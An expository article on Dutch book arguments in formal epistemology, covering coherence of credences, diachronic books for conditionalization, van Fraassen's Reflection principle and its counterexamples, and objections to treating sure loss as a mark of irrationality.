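# Non-exploitability as a standard for rational belief revision

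## Credences, bets and sure loss

Non-exploitability is a standard for judging the beliefs of an agent (a person, firm or computer program) by what would happen if someone bet against them. An agent is exploitable if a bettor, trading at the prices the agent's beliefs imply, can make it lose money without risking a comparable loss. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey introduced the idea in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability", and the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. Both used it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. It is harder to determine whether non-exploitability is also a sound standard for how beliefs should change, especially for an agent that cannot work out everything its beliefs imply.

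### Credence as a price

Beliefs vary in strength. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, is more confident that a coin will land heads than that it will rain in Canberra tomorrow, and still more confident that 2 + 2 = 4. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence and give it a number between 0 and 1. Philosophers in the betting tradition treat this number as a price, which ties it to something observable. An agent has credence p in X if p dollars is the most it would pay for a bet that pays $1 if X is true and nothing otherwise, and also the least it would accept for selling that bet.

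An agent who buys and sells bets on a proposition at the same price has no protection against a bettor who spots a mistake in that price, because the bettor chooses which side to take. A currency dealer has some protection against such customers because the dealer buys at one rate and sells at a higher one.

The price someone will pay for a bet doesn't always match her credence. Someone who is a dollar short of the bus fare home may gamble at odds she knows to be poor. She may also firmly believe something that nobody could ever check, yet pay very little for a bet on it, since the bet would never pay out. A common fix is to set the stakes in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, instead of money. Hájek objects that utility is usually defined through a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected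 utility under some probability function. The representation theorem already supplies an argument for probabilities, so the betting argument adds little. The betting theorems apply most cleanly to an agent that values money linearly and will either buy or sell bets at its stated prices.

### A Dutch book

Suppose such an agent has credence 1/3 that a coin will land heads and credence 1/3 that it will not. A bettor buys both bets from the agent, at 1/3 each, and so pays 2/3. One of the two bets must win, so the bettor collects 1. From the agent's side the accounts look like this:

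| | Heads | Not heads |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sells the bet on heads for 1/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 |
| Agent sells the bet on not-heads for 1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| Total | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The agent is down 1/3 however the coin falls. This is a Dutch book: a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. (Ramsey already wrote of "a book being made against you". The fuller phrase was in print by 1955, and Hájek regards the stories that trace it to canny Dutch merchants as speculation.)

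An agent also faces a sure loss if its credences in a sentence and its negation add up to more than 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Dutch book arguments, an agent has credence 0.51 in both. The bettor now sells bets to the agent instead of buying them, and the agent pays 1.02 for a pair that returns exactly 1.

No single bet in these cases looks bad to the agent. The same encyclopedia's main entry, *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the calculation. The expected value of a bet is its payoff if the proposition is true times the credence in the proposition, plus its payoff if the proposition is false times one minus that credence. For the sale of the bet on heads, this is (−2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3), which is zero. The formula gives not-heads a weight of 2/3, one minus the credence in heads, but the agent's stated credence in not-heads is 1/3. The agent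 in effect has two prices for the same outcome, and the bettor profits from the difference.

### The theorem and its converse

The coin case is an instance of the Dutch book theorem, usually credited to Ramsey and de Finetti: if an agent's credences are incoherent, there is a Dutch book against it. Credences over a finite set of sentences are coherent if they satisfy the three laws of probability. No credence is negative; every tautology has credence 1; and if two sentences cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

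The proof takes the laws one at a time. Hájek's version goes as follows.

- If the agent's price for some bet is −n, it will pay someone n to take the bet off its hands. The bet itself can only cost it more, so it loses at least n.
- If its price t for a tautology is below 1, the bettor buys the bet, which is bound to pay, and the agent loses 1 − t. If t is above 1, the bettor sells, and the agent loses t − 1.
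- Let P and Q be incompatible, with prices p and q, and let r be the price of "P or Q". If r is greater than p + q, the bettor sells the agent the bet on "P or Q" and buys the other two from it. The agent is at once out of pocket by r − (p + q). No later event changes this: if P or Q turns out true the agent receives 1 and pays out 1, and if neither does, no money moves. If r is less than p + q, the bettor reverses every trade.

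*A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (Negri 2018) describes a bet by a sentence, a price x and a stake r, where a negative stake turns the buyer into the seller. The buyer's payoff is r(V − x), where V is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. For any two sentences A and B, compatible or not, the truth value of "A or B" plus that of "A and B" equals the truth value of A plus that of B. If a bettor places a stake of r on each sentence on one side of this identity and −r on each sentence on the other, the truth values cancel and the total payoff depends only on r and the prices.

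Say the agent has credence 0.5 in rain, 0.4 in wind, 0.8 in at least one of them and 0.2 in both. The bettor sells it bets on the last two for a total of 1.0 and buys bets on the first two from it for 0.9. If it is calm and dry, no bet pays out. If it is wet or windy but not both, the agent receives 1 and owes 1. If it is both, the agent receives 2 and owes 2. The agent therefore loses 0.1 in every case. The argument assumes that an agent which finds each bet acceptable will accept the whole set, an assumption philosophers call the package principle.

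So incoherence exposes an agent to sure loss. This alone is no reason to be coherent, because the theorem leaves open whether coherent agents are exposed too. Hájek compares it to arguing for a rule on the grounds that everyone who breaks it will eventually die, when everyone who keeps it will die too. The argument also needs the converse theorem, that there is no Dutch book against coherent credences. Kemeny proved this in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), and Lehman proved it independently the same year.

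*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that the proof needs only expectations. If the agent's prices are probabilities, every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero under those probabilities. Expectations add, so any finite set of such bets also has an expected value of zero. A Dutch book loses in every possible outcome, so its expected value would be negative, and no such set of bets can be a Dutch book.

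Together, the Dutch book theorem and its converse imply that an agent's credences are safe from Dutch books if and only if they obey the laws of probability, so the agent has something to gain by obeying those laws. Hájek allows that a weaker converse might be enough. If everyone who breaks a rule is exposed to sure loss, and at least some of those who keep the rule are not, then keeping it offers some hope of avoiding the loss.

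Neither theorem shows that coherent credences are accurate. An agent with credence 0.99 that a fair coin will land heads and 0.01 that it will not is coherent. It will lose a lot of money if it bets at those odds over many tosses, but there is no Dutch book against it.

### Bad luck, better information and bad prices

An agent that pays 1/2 for a bet that returns 1 on heads loses 1/2 if the coin lands tails. Its prices may still be sound, because it would have gained 1/2 if the coin had landed heads.

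Suppose instead that the bettor has already seen that the coin landed tails when she sells the agent the bet. She cannot lose, but her profit comes from what she knows about the coin, and the agent's prices might again be as good as its evidence allows. As Hájek explains, a bettor who knows how every bet will turn out can take money from the agent in the actual circumstances, but not in various other circumstances that might have obtained. The same bet would have made the agent money if the coin had landed heads.

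By contrast, the agent with credence 1/3 in heads and 1/3 in not-heads loses whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the bettor can ensure this by knowing only the agent's prices and nothing about the coin. The fault lies in the agent's own credences, and the agent could in principle find it by inspecting them. Whether a fault of this sort amounts to irrationality is disputed.

To keep these cases apart, writers usually stipulate that the bettor knows the agent's prices but knows no more than the agent about contingent facts, those that could have been otherwise. Hájek remarks that the classical argument does not strictly need this. A bettor who finds the right set of bets by luck is as sure to win as one who plans them, and even an all-knowing bettor cannot make a coherent agent lose in every possible outcome.

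The stipulation that the bettor knows no more than the agent matters more when the bets are made at different times. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in heads today and will see the coin tomorrow. A bettor who already knows that the coin shows heads can pay 1/2 today for a bet that pays 1 if heads, then sell it back tomorrow for 1. She gains 1/2 without risk from an agent that has only learned. If such trades counted as exploitation, any agent that learned from its evidence would be exploitable, and the standard could not distinguish good ways of learning from bad ones. A bettor who knows no more than the agent risks losing her 1/2, because the bet is worthless if the coin shows tails.

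The stipulation covers only contingent facts. The bettor has no advantage in logic because the classical argument assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

### Credences at a time and credences over time

The Dutch book theorem concerns prices that an agent posts at one moment. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 on Monday that it will rain on Saturday and 0.7 that it won't. On Tuesday, having learned nothing, it has credences 0.9 and 0.1. Its credences are coherent on each day, so a bettor who trades with it on only one day cannot guarantee it a loss. The probability axioms alone do not constrain how an agent's credences at one time should relate to its credences at another, a gap that Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". Any such constraint is a further principle that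 needs its own argument.

Bayesians hold that rational credences obey the laws of probability, and the principle most of them favour uses conditional credence. One's credence in H given E, written P(H | E), is one's credence in "H and E" divided by one's credence in E, provided the latter is above zero. Conditional credence can also be read as a price. De Finetti considered a bet on H conditional on E, which pays 1 if both are true, pays nothing if E is true and H is false, and refunds the purchase price if E is false. Suppose the agent's price for this bet is c. Two ordinary bets together yield the same payments, one that pays 1 if "H and E" is true and one that pays c if E is false. Together they cost P(H and E) + c(1 − P(E)). If c differs from this sum, the bettor can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. The agent therefore avoids a sure loss only if c equals the sum, which means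 that c = P(H and E)/P(E).

The value you place on a conditional bet can differ from your conditional credence. Hájek shows this with a case adapted from Colin Howson. You may think it very unlikely that you would know the CIA was spying on you, given that it was. But a bet that you know, conditional on the spying, is worth a lot to you, because you will know about the spying once you find out that the condition holds.

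All this concerns credences at a single time, including P(H | E), which the agent has before it learns whether E is true. The rule of conditionalization connects P(H | E) with later credences. If E is the strongest proposition the agent becomes certain of, its new credence in H should equal its old credence in H given E.

An agent considering the roll of a fair die has credence 1/6 in a six and 1/2 in an even number, so its credence in a six given an even number is 1/3. If it learns only that the number is even and conditionalizes, its new credences in a two, a four and a six are each 1/3. Another agent with the same initial credences and evidence might instead move to 1/2 for a six and 1/4 each for a two and a four. Its credences obey the laws of probability both before and after, so any fault must lie in how it changed them. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (Rescorla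 2022) recounts David Lewis's proof that bets at different times can inflict a sure loss on an agent that follows any updating rule other than conditionalization.

Whether conditionalization leaves an agent exploitable also depends on how strictly one defines exploitation. An agent that conditionalizes on a non-tautology E becomes certain of E and will then pay 1 for a bet on E that pays at most 1. It cannot gain from this bet, and it loses in some logically possible outcomes. Negri calls a set of bets with this feature a weak Dutch book. If exposure to weak Dutch books counted against an agent, conditionalization would fail the test that philosophers use to support it. Hájek reports that John Earman saw this as a serious internal problem for Bayesianism. The agent can reply that it is certain the losing outcomes will not occur. That reply would not work against an ordinary Dutch book, because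 the agent then loses in every outcome, including the ones it expects.

Extending the standard from credences at one time to changes in credence therefore raises three questions. Is non-exploitability a sound standard for belief revision, or can an agent fail it and still revise its beliefs well? Which algorithms, if any, meet it when time and computing power are limited? And what does meeting it guarantee about an agent's credences, preferences and choices?

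## Betting arguments for how beliefs should change

David Lewis's argument is still the main betting argument for conditionalization. It uses a diachronic Dutch book, in which the bettor places bets at different times and her credences change in between. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973 and credited it to Lewis, whose own version did not appear until 1999, as Rescorla recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*.

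### The Lewis–Teller argument

Let E be a positive result on a medical test and H the claim that the patient has the disease. An agent has credence 0.5 in E and 0.8 in H given E. If the result is positive, however, its credence in H will be only 0.6, and a bettor can exploit this difference.

- Today she sells the agent, for 0.80, a bet that pays 1 if H is true. She will refund the price if E is false.
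- Today she also sells it, for 0.10, a bet that pays 0.20 if E is true.
- Tomorrow, if the agent has learned E, she buys the first bet back for 0.60.

The agent regards each price as fair at the time of the trade. The first price is its credence in H given E, the second is 0.5 × 0.20, and the third is its new credence in H. It ends up with these gains and losses:

| | E true | E false |
|---|---|---|
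| Buys the bet on H, called off if E is false | −0.80 | 0 |
| Sells that bet back after learning E | +0.60 | no trade |
| Buys the bet on E | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The agent's loss doesn't depend on whether the patient has the disease, because the agent has sold its bet on H before anyone finds out. The small bet on E makes the loss certain. Without it, the agent would lose 0.20 after a positive result and break even after a negative one.

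*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives the general result. Let d be the agent's credence in E, n its credence in H given E, and r the credence in H that it will adopt on learning E. The agent gains d(r − n) from these trades whatever happens. In this example, that is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.10, a loss. If r is greater than n, the bettor reverses every trade and the agent still loses. The agent avoids a sure loss only if r equals n, as conditionalization requires.

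### What the bettor has to know

The argument assumes that the agent trades at prices matching its credences on both days. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that a sensible agent would foresee tomorrow's trade and turn down today's. Briggs sides with Brian Skyrms, who answered them in 1993.

The argument also assumes that the propositions the agent might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and that the agent learns the true one. Suppose the result could be positive without the agent hearing of it. The bettor, who learns only what the agent learns, would then not buy back the bet on H. If the patient did have the disease, the agent would gain 0.20 on that bet and 0.10 on the other.

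The argument's key premise is that the bettor knows the agent's updating rule in advance. She has to decide today whether to sell or buy the bet on H, and the right choice depends on what the agent will do tomorrow. Say she sells it for 0.80, expecting the agent to drop to 0.6, and the agent instead rises to 0.9. Buying the bet back now costs her 0.90. The agent is up 0.20 if the result is positive and down 0.10 if it is negative, which is a good gamble for the agent, not a Dutch book. In Rescorla's statement of the premise, the bettor knows from the start whether the new credence will be above or below the old conditional one. To choose the right stake for the bet on E, she also needs some idea of the size of the difference.

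The bettor knows the agent's rule, just as she knows its prices, but she knows no more than the agent does about E or H. She therefore lacks the unfair advantage of a bettor who has already seen the test result. An agent with a settled rule could do the same calculation and discover the loss for itself. But if the agent has no settled rule, the bettor cannot construct the book, because there is no rule for her to know.

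### The converse, and evidence that may be false

Like the argument for the laws of probability, this argument needs a converse theorem. Skyrms proved in 1987 that no diachronic Dutch book can be made against an agent if its credences obey the laws of probability and it conditionalizes on the member of the partition that it learns.

The reason is again that expectations add. Whatever the agent learns, tomorrow's trades have an expected value of zero by its new credences, which for an agent that conditionalizes are its old credences given the evidence. Averaging over the possible pieces of evidence, weighted by today's credence in each, shows that tomorrow's trades also have an expected value of zero by today's credences. So do today's trades, and so does the bettor's whole strategy, which therefore cannot cost the agent money in every outcome. In the medical example, an agent that conditionalizes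 sells its bet on H back for the 0.80 it paid and is left with a fair bet on the test result.

Evidence often makes a proposition more likely without making it certain. For such cases, Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule on which the agent changes her credences in the members of a partition but keeps her credences conditional on each member the same. Brad Armendt (1980) and Skyrms (1987) constructed Dutch books against agents who violate this rule. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that the theorems for conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule depend on non-trivial assumptions about which evidence the agent might acquire.

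One such assumption is that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. People misread instruments and believe liars, so this assumption is often false, and Lewis's bets then no longer guarantee that the agent loses money. Suppose the test result is positive but the agent and the bettor both misread it as negative. The bettor doesn't buy back the bet on H, and if the patient has the disease, the agent comes out 0.30 ahead.

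Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* closes this gap by changing the last trade. Tomorrow the bettor offers to buy a bet on H for 0.60 that is called off if E is false, and she makes this offer whatever she and the agent believe about the result. If the agent is certain of E, it finds the price fair, because its credence in H is now 0.6. If it is certain that E is false, it expects the trade to be called off and has no reason to refuse. If E is in fact true, the agent has bought at 0.80 and sold at 0.60, and its gain on the bet on E reduces the total loss to 0.10. If E is in fact false, both bets on H are called off and the agent loses the 0.10 it paid for the bet on E. The loss no longer depends on anyone reading the result correctly.

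Conversely, an agent that conditionalizes is safe from such books even when its evidence may be false. In *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, Pettigrew (2020) derives Rescorla's argument as a special case of one that covers many other kinds of updating.

Conditional credence, defined as a ratio, is also undefined when the evidence had a credence of zero. This can happen when the evidence is the exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, if each value has probability zero. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla (2018) proves both theorems for a version of the rule based on Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability. *Non-factive Kolmogorov conditionalization*, also by Rescorla, drops these theorems' assumption that the evidence is true as well. A more serious objection is that the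 same betting strategy seems to support a principle that most philosophers reject.

### Reflection

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen applied the strategy to an agent's opinions about its own future credences. He defended the principle of reflection: an agent's credence in X, given that its future credence in X will be r, should be r. It follows that the agent's credence today should equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely each is. If an agent thinks its future credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, its credence now should be 0.6.

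The principle works well for an agent that expects to learn by conditionalizing. Suppose that before a fair die is rolled, the agent knows it will learn only whether the number is odd or even. Its credence in a six will rise to 1/3 if the number is even and fall to 0 if it is odd. Its future credence will therefore be 1/3 exactly when the number is even, and its present credence in a six given an even number is already 1/3. Its present unconditional credence, 1/6, is the average of 1/3 and 0.

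The book against an agent that violates reflection has the same form as Lewis's. In the medical example, E becomes "tomorrow my credence in H will be 0.6". If the agent has credence 0.5 in this proposition and 0.8 in H given this proposition, the same three trades cost the agent 0.10 whatever happens. The bettor doesn't need to know an updating rule, because the condition already specifies the agent's new credence. She only needs to find out tomorrow whether the condition is met.

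David Christensen's 1991 counterexample to Reflection involves a drug called LSQ, which makes anyone who takes it 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman knows that a coin toss will decide whether someone slips her the drug tonight, and that nothing else could make her so confident. Today she has credence 0.01 that she can fly, and the same credence on the supposition that she'll be 99 percent confident of it tomorrow. Reflection requires her credence on that supposition to be 0.99. This is plainly bad advice, since being drugged is no evidence that she can fly.

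Yet the bettor can make money from the woman. Today the bettor buys from her, for 0.01, a bet that pays 1 if the woman can fly and is called off unless tomorrow's credence is 0.99. The bettor also sells her, for 0.49, a bet that pays 0.98 if tomorrow's credence is 0.99. If the drug takes effect, the bettor sells her a bet on flying for 0.99. The payoffs of the two bets on flying cancel, leaving the woman down 0.98 on those trades and up 0.49 on the other. If she doesn't get the drug, she loses the 0.49 she paid today. She loses 0.49 either way, although her beliefs today are entirely sensible.

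Expecting to forget something causes similar trouble. In a case from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti for dinner. You expect that you'll later forget what you ate tonight and remember only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten. Your credence that you had spaghetti tonight will then reasonably be 0.1. Reflection requires you to adopt that credence now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

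Frank Arntzenius describes a case in which the guardians of Shangri-La toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes there by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain path can see the mountains, but knows that on arrival her credence in having come that way will be 1/2. She will still have her memories of the mountains, but she will be unable to rule out that the guardians gave her false ones.

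Van Fraassen (1995) continued to defend reflection, in a more general form and without relying on Dutch books. He compared most of the counterexamples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens. He also argued that conditionalization entails reflection. Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2007 that this holds only if the agent is certain that it will conditionalize, and the woman who may be drugged is not certain of that.

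### Christensen's couple

If reflection is false, a sure loss from bets at different times isn't always a sign of irrationality. Christensen drew a sweeping conclusion from this in "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991). Suppose a wife has credence 0.8 in H and her husband has credence 0.6. A bettor sells the wife a bet on H for 0.80 and buys the same bet from the husband for 0.60. The bets cancel, so the household loses 0.20 whether or not H is true.

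Christensen compared a person's earlier and later selves to a husband and wife who disagree. A bettor can profit from the couple's disagreement, but on his account neither spouse is irrational. Likewise, believing something on Monday and its negation on Tuesday is no more inconsistent than two people holding opposite beliefs. On this view, a diachronic Dutch book shows only that the agent has changed its mind, which would undermine Lewis's argument as well as van Fraassen's.

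Briggs replies that Christensen's view is too permissive. People reason from their earlier beliefs and make plans for their later selves to carry out, and neither makes sense unless those selves cohere better than two strangers would. A requirement of coherence over time should let people change their minds, but rule out policies for doing so that seem senseless to them now. Conditionalization meets this requirement because the agent's present conditional credences determine its response to each piece of evidence.

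That reply defends coherence over time, but reflection is also a principle about coherence over time. In 1994, Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock proposed that reflection is a norm with exceptions. They describe an agent, Rational Joe, who sometimes misjudges his evidence but expects to overestimate it as much as he underestimates it. Briggs finds this unsatisfying because the people in the counterexamples need not have made any mistake. The woman may never get the drug, but she only has to admit that she might, and it is hard to see what is wrong with acknowledging one's fallibility.

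### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs's own solution begins with a restricted principle, Qualified Reflection, under which an agent should obey reflection if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. This follows from the laws of probability, given a few idealizing assumptions, including that the agent knows its own credences perfectly. The reason, which the die case illustrates, is that if a future credence of r can arise only from conditionalizing on true evidence, then supposing that one's credence will be r amounts to supposing that some piece of evidence that would justify r is true.

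For everyone else, Briggs proposes that an agent's credence in X, given that its future credence will be r, should be r − D, where D is the amount by which it expects r to exceed what conditionalizing on true evidence would support. For the woman and the drug, D is 0.98, and her credence in flying stays at 0.01. In Maher's example, you are 90 percent certain that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so eloquent that he will make you completely certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows, a 5 percent chance that he guessed right and a 5 percent chance that he guessed wrong. Your credence in heads, given that he will convince you of it, should therefore be 0.95 instead of 1.

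This formula, which Briggs calls Distorted Reflection, follows from the probability laws. It breaks a difficult conditional credence into parts that are easier to estimate. With it, reflection also still applies in some proposed counterexamples. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reason. The example suggests that she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs argues that if she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading, she should lower her credence now.

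Even people who rightly violate reflection are open to a Dutch book. Briggs argues that such a book can expose either of two faults, incoherence or self-doubt. An agent is incoherent if its beliefs conflict, like someone who believes both A and not-A. An agent is self-doubting if it suspects that its beliefs are incoherent, like someone who believes that she believes both A and not-A. The self-doubter must be wrong about either A or her own mind. But she could in fact believe both, and she may have good evidence that she does.

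To tell the two apart, Briggs adapts a point from the philosopher G. E. Moore. It would be odd to believe both that it is raining and that you don't believe it is raining, but you can suppose both without contradiction, since you might have failed to notice the rain. You can't suppose without contradiction that it is both raining and not raining. Under Briggs's suppositional test, violating conditionalization is incoherent, but people who violate reflection may only doubt themselves. The woman fears that she'll be confident tomorrow of something false, and she can suppose this without contradiction. In the medical example, the agent has one price today for a bet on the disease given a positive result and a rule that sets a different price for that same case, a conflict that doesn't depend on the agent doubting its own mind.

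If Briggs is right, the timing of the bets does not matter. Jordan Howard Sobel's 1987 book supports this by using van Fraassen's strategy against an agent's credences at a single time. Suppose you saw a crime and are 95 percent confident that John did it, but you know that very confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Your credence that John did it, conditional on your present credence being 0.95, might then sensibly be below 0.95. Sobel's bets appear to guarantee you a loss, even though you place them all at once. Self-doubt can account for this case, but Christensen's appeal to the difference between earlier and later selves cannot.

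Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that the test is too strict a standard for coherence and classes some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014), Mahtani proposes instead that a genuine Dutch book must lose the agent money however one interprets the non-logical words in the bets. The book for reflection fails this criterion because it depends on what "my credence tomorrow" means. Mahtani leaves open whether the book for conditionalization passes. Rescorla rejects the criterion, arguing that people bet on what a sentence means, so what its words might have meant is irrelevant.

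### Does the bettor know what the agent believes?

Rescorla separates the two arguments without appealing to self-doubt. Van Fraassen's bettor has to find out tomorrow whether the agent's credence has reached the value named in the bets. If the woman takes the drug and becomes 99 percent confident that she can fly, but the bettor fails to notice, the bettor doesn't make the final sale. Because she still can't fly, she keeps the 0.01 she received for the bet on flying, and she gains 0.49 on the other bet. She ends up 0.50 ahead, so her loss was not certain.

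Rescorla argues that people are often wrong about their own minds, so we can't assume that the woman knows her own credence, or that the bettor is entitled to know it because she does. For example, a defence lawyer may think his client is guilty but convince himself that he doesn't. Some philosophers have argued that such mistakes are also open to a Dutch book. If someone is certain that her credence in H is 0.7 and it is really 0.6, a bettor can sell her a losing bet on what her credence is. But this is like losing a bet on heads when the coin has already landed tails, because her credence could have been 0.7, in which case she would have won.

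Someone betting against an agent that fails to conditionalize needs only to know its rule on the first day and doesn't need this access to its mind on the second. Rescorla's converse theorem also implies that an agent that conditionalizes can't be exploited, whether or not it satisfies reflection. In the odd case where such an agent becomes certain that its new credence in flying is 0.99, it conditionalizes on that and ends up with credence 0.01. It is wrong about its own credence, but it won't pay 0.99 for the bet.

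If the bettor chooses an agent whose beliefs about its own credences happen to be right, the agent will in fact lose. But Rescorla argues that a loss is sure only if the agent itself can see no possible way to avoid it. Someone with credence 0.2 that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star, would consider 0.20 a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if this is true. If she sells the bet at that price, she is bound to lose 0.80, because both are the planet Venus and could not have been different things. But from her point of view, she might have won. Likewise, an agent that allows for mistakes about its own credences can see possible outcomes in which it doesn't lose money on van Fraassen's bets.

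In *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), van Fraassen replied that Rescorla's analysis uses a weakened concept of sure loss and weakened conditions on how well agents know their own minds. That description is fair, and Rescorla's defence does not cover an agent that has, and knows it has, perfect access to its own credences. Briggs's distinction still applies to such an agent, because Briggs assumes perfect introspection and finds that people who expect to be drugged may violate reflection even so.

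### A constraint on plans

A claim about plans survives these objections. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states the conclusion of Lewis's argument as the claim that an agent ought to plan to update by conditioning on new evidence. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) gives a precise version, called Plan Conditionalization. Suppose an agent knows that it will learn exactly one of the propositions E₁ to Eₙ, has a credence in each, and has a plan for which new credences to adopt after learning each one. For every Eᵢ in which the agent's credence is above zero, the plan should assign to each proposition X the agent's current credence in X given Eᵢ.

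On this reading, Christensen's comparison does not undermine the argument. Today, the agent in the medical example has both a conditional credence of 0.8 and a plan to move to 0.6. The wife's credence of 0.8 does not commit her to her husband's 0.6. If the couple opened a joint betting account and agreed in advance to accept bets at either person's price, they would have a bad plan without either person having an irrational belief.

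The woman who may be drugged can fully satisfy Plan Conditionalization. She plans to respond to her evidence as she should, but expects that she might not carry out the plan. That expectation makes her credences violate Reflection, even though her plan is sound.

The argument doesn't extend to every actual change of belief. Suppose the agent plans to move to 0.8 on a positive result, receives the result, thinks again and settles on 0.6. A bettor who sold it the bet on H for 0.80 can buy it back for 0.60 at a profit. But the day before, she didn't know whether to sell or buy, and if the agent had settled on 0.9, the same trade would have lost her money. The agent's departure from its plan may be unwise, but it never exposed the agent to a sure loss.

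The argument also doesn't apply when an agent can't form the plan. To form one, the agent must be able to list what it might learn and already have a credence in each item. Rescorla notes that the theorems don't cover an agent that acquires new concepts and so comes to consider propositions it could not have considered before.

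## What a guaranteed loss shows about rationality

The Dutch book theorems are arithmetic about prices. They show that a bettor can take money from certain agents whatever happens. To conclude that those agents are irrational, one also has to accept four claims:

- An agent's credences commit it to regarding certain bets as fair.
- If several bets are fair one at a time, they are fair together.
- An agent that regards a sure loss as fair has a defect.
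- The defect lies in the agent's beliefs, not just in its choices or values.

Philosophers have attacked all of them.

### Refusing to bet

Someone with credence 1/3 in heads and 1/3 in not-heads can keep her money by declining to bet, and she may never meet anyone who wants to exploit her. Hájek points out that you can only die a painful death in Venice if you go there, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. The mere possibility of meeting a clever bettor is just as weak a reason to change one's beliefs.

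Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1976) considered agents who are forced to post betting prices before an opponent picks the stakes and the side. Incoherent prices are usually imprudent under these rules, but the prices an agent posts under duress need not match its credences. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Dutch Book Arguments*, discusses an agent that knows some claim is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. A price of 1/2 exposes it to a sure loss, while a price of 0 or 1 might be exactly right. The agent may therefore do better to guess, even though its evidence supports a credence in between.

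An agent can also protect itself by charging more for bets than it pays for them. If it never pays more than 0 for a bet that returns 1, and never sells one for less than 1, nobody can profit from it, but nobody can infer its beliefs from its prices either. A narrower gap can also prevent a guaranteed loss. For example, an agent is safe from one if it buys bets on heads and on not-heads at 1/3 each and sells them at 2/3 each, even though neither the two buying prices nor the two selling prices add up to 1.

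Most defenders of the argument therefore don't claim that the agent will bet. In David Christensen's version, credences "sanction" bets as fair, whether or not anyone places them. It is still unclear which bets incoherent credences sanction. As Vineberg reports, Brian Hedden noticed in 2013 that the usual calculation assumes that the credence in not-X is one minus the credence in X, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove.

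Suppose instead that the agent with credences 1/3 and 1/3 weights each outcome by its actual credence in that outcome. Buying the bet on heads at price x is then worth 1/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x, which is zero when x is 1/2. The bet on not-heads has the same fair price. An agent that trades both bets at 1/2 avoids the earlier Dutch book, although its credences still add up to only 2/3. Defining credence as a price rules this agent out, but the theorem is then about prices, and applying it to beliefs requires a further argument.

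### Adding up the bets

Under the package principle, a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth separately. Without this principle, an agent could find every bet in a Dutch book acceptable and still reject the book as a whole.

Vineberg describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. He would risk 2 dollars on either of two wagers for the chance to buy a newspaper, but he won't take both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. Measuring the bets in utility helps only if the utilities are additive. One bet can also affect another's prospects. Hájek imagines being confident both that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. But she hates his betting on politics, so a bet on Labour makes the bet on her mood less likely to win.

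One could restrict the argument to bets that don't interfere with each other. Hájek replies that an agent might be incoherent only about propositions on which bets do interfere, and the restricted argument would not cover that incoherence.

The principle is less plausible for infinite sets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden, which matters to her more than any amount of apple. She is better off taking each piece, considered separately, but if she takes them all, she loses far more than she gains. They conclude that a perfectly rational agent can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

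Skyrms replied to Levi and Maher that when bets are made at different times, the bettor can make the agent lose even if the agent sees the loss coming. The medical example suggests one way to do this. Suppose that after a positive result the bettor will offer 0.60 for a bet on the disease, whatever the agent does today. An agent that plans to accept already expects, by today's credences, to lose 0.20 if the result is positive, or 0.10 on average. Refusing today's bets doesn't remove that expected loss. If the bettor pays the agent an extra cent to take today's bets, the agent does better on average by taking them, and it then loses 0.09 for certain.

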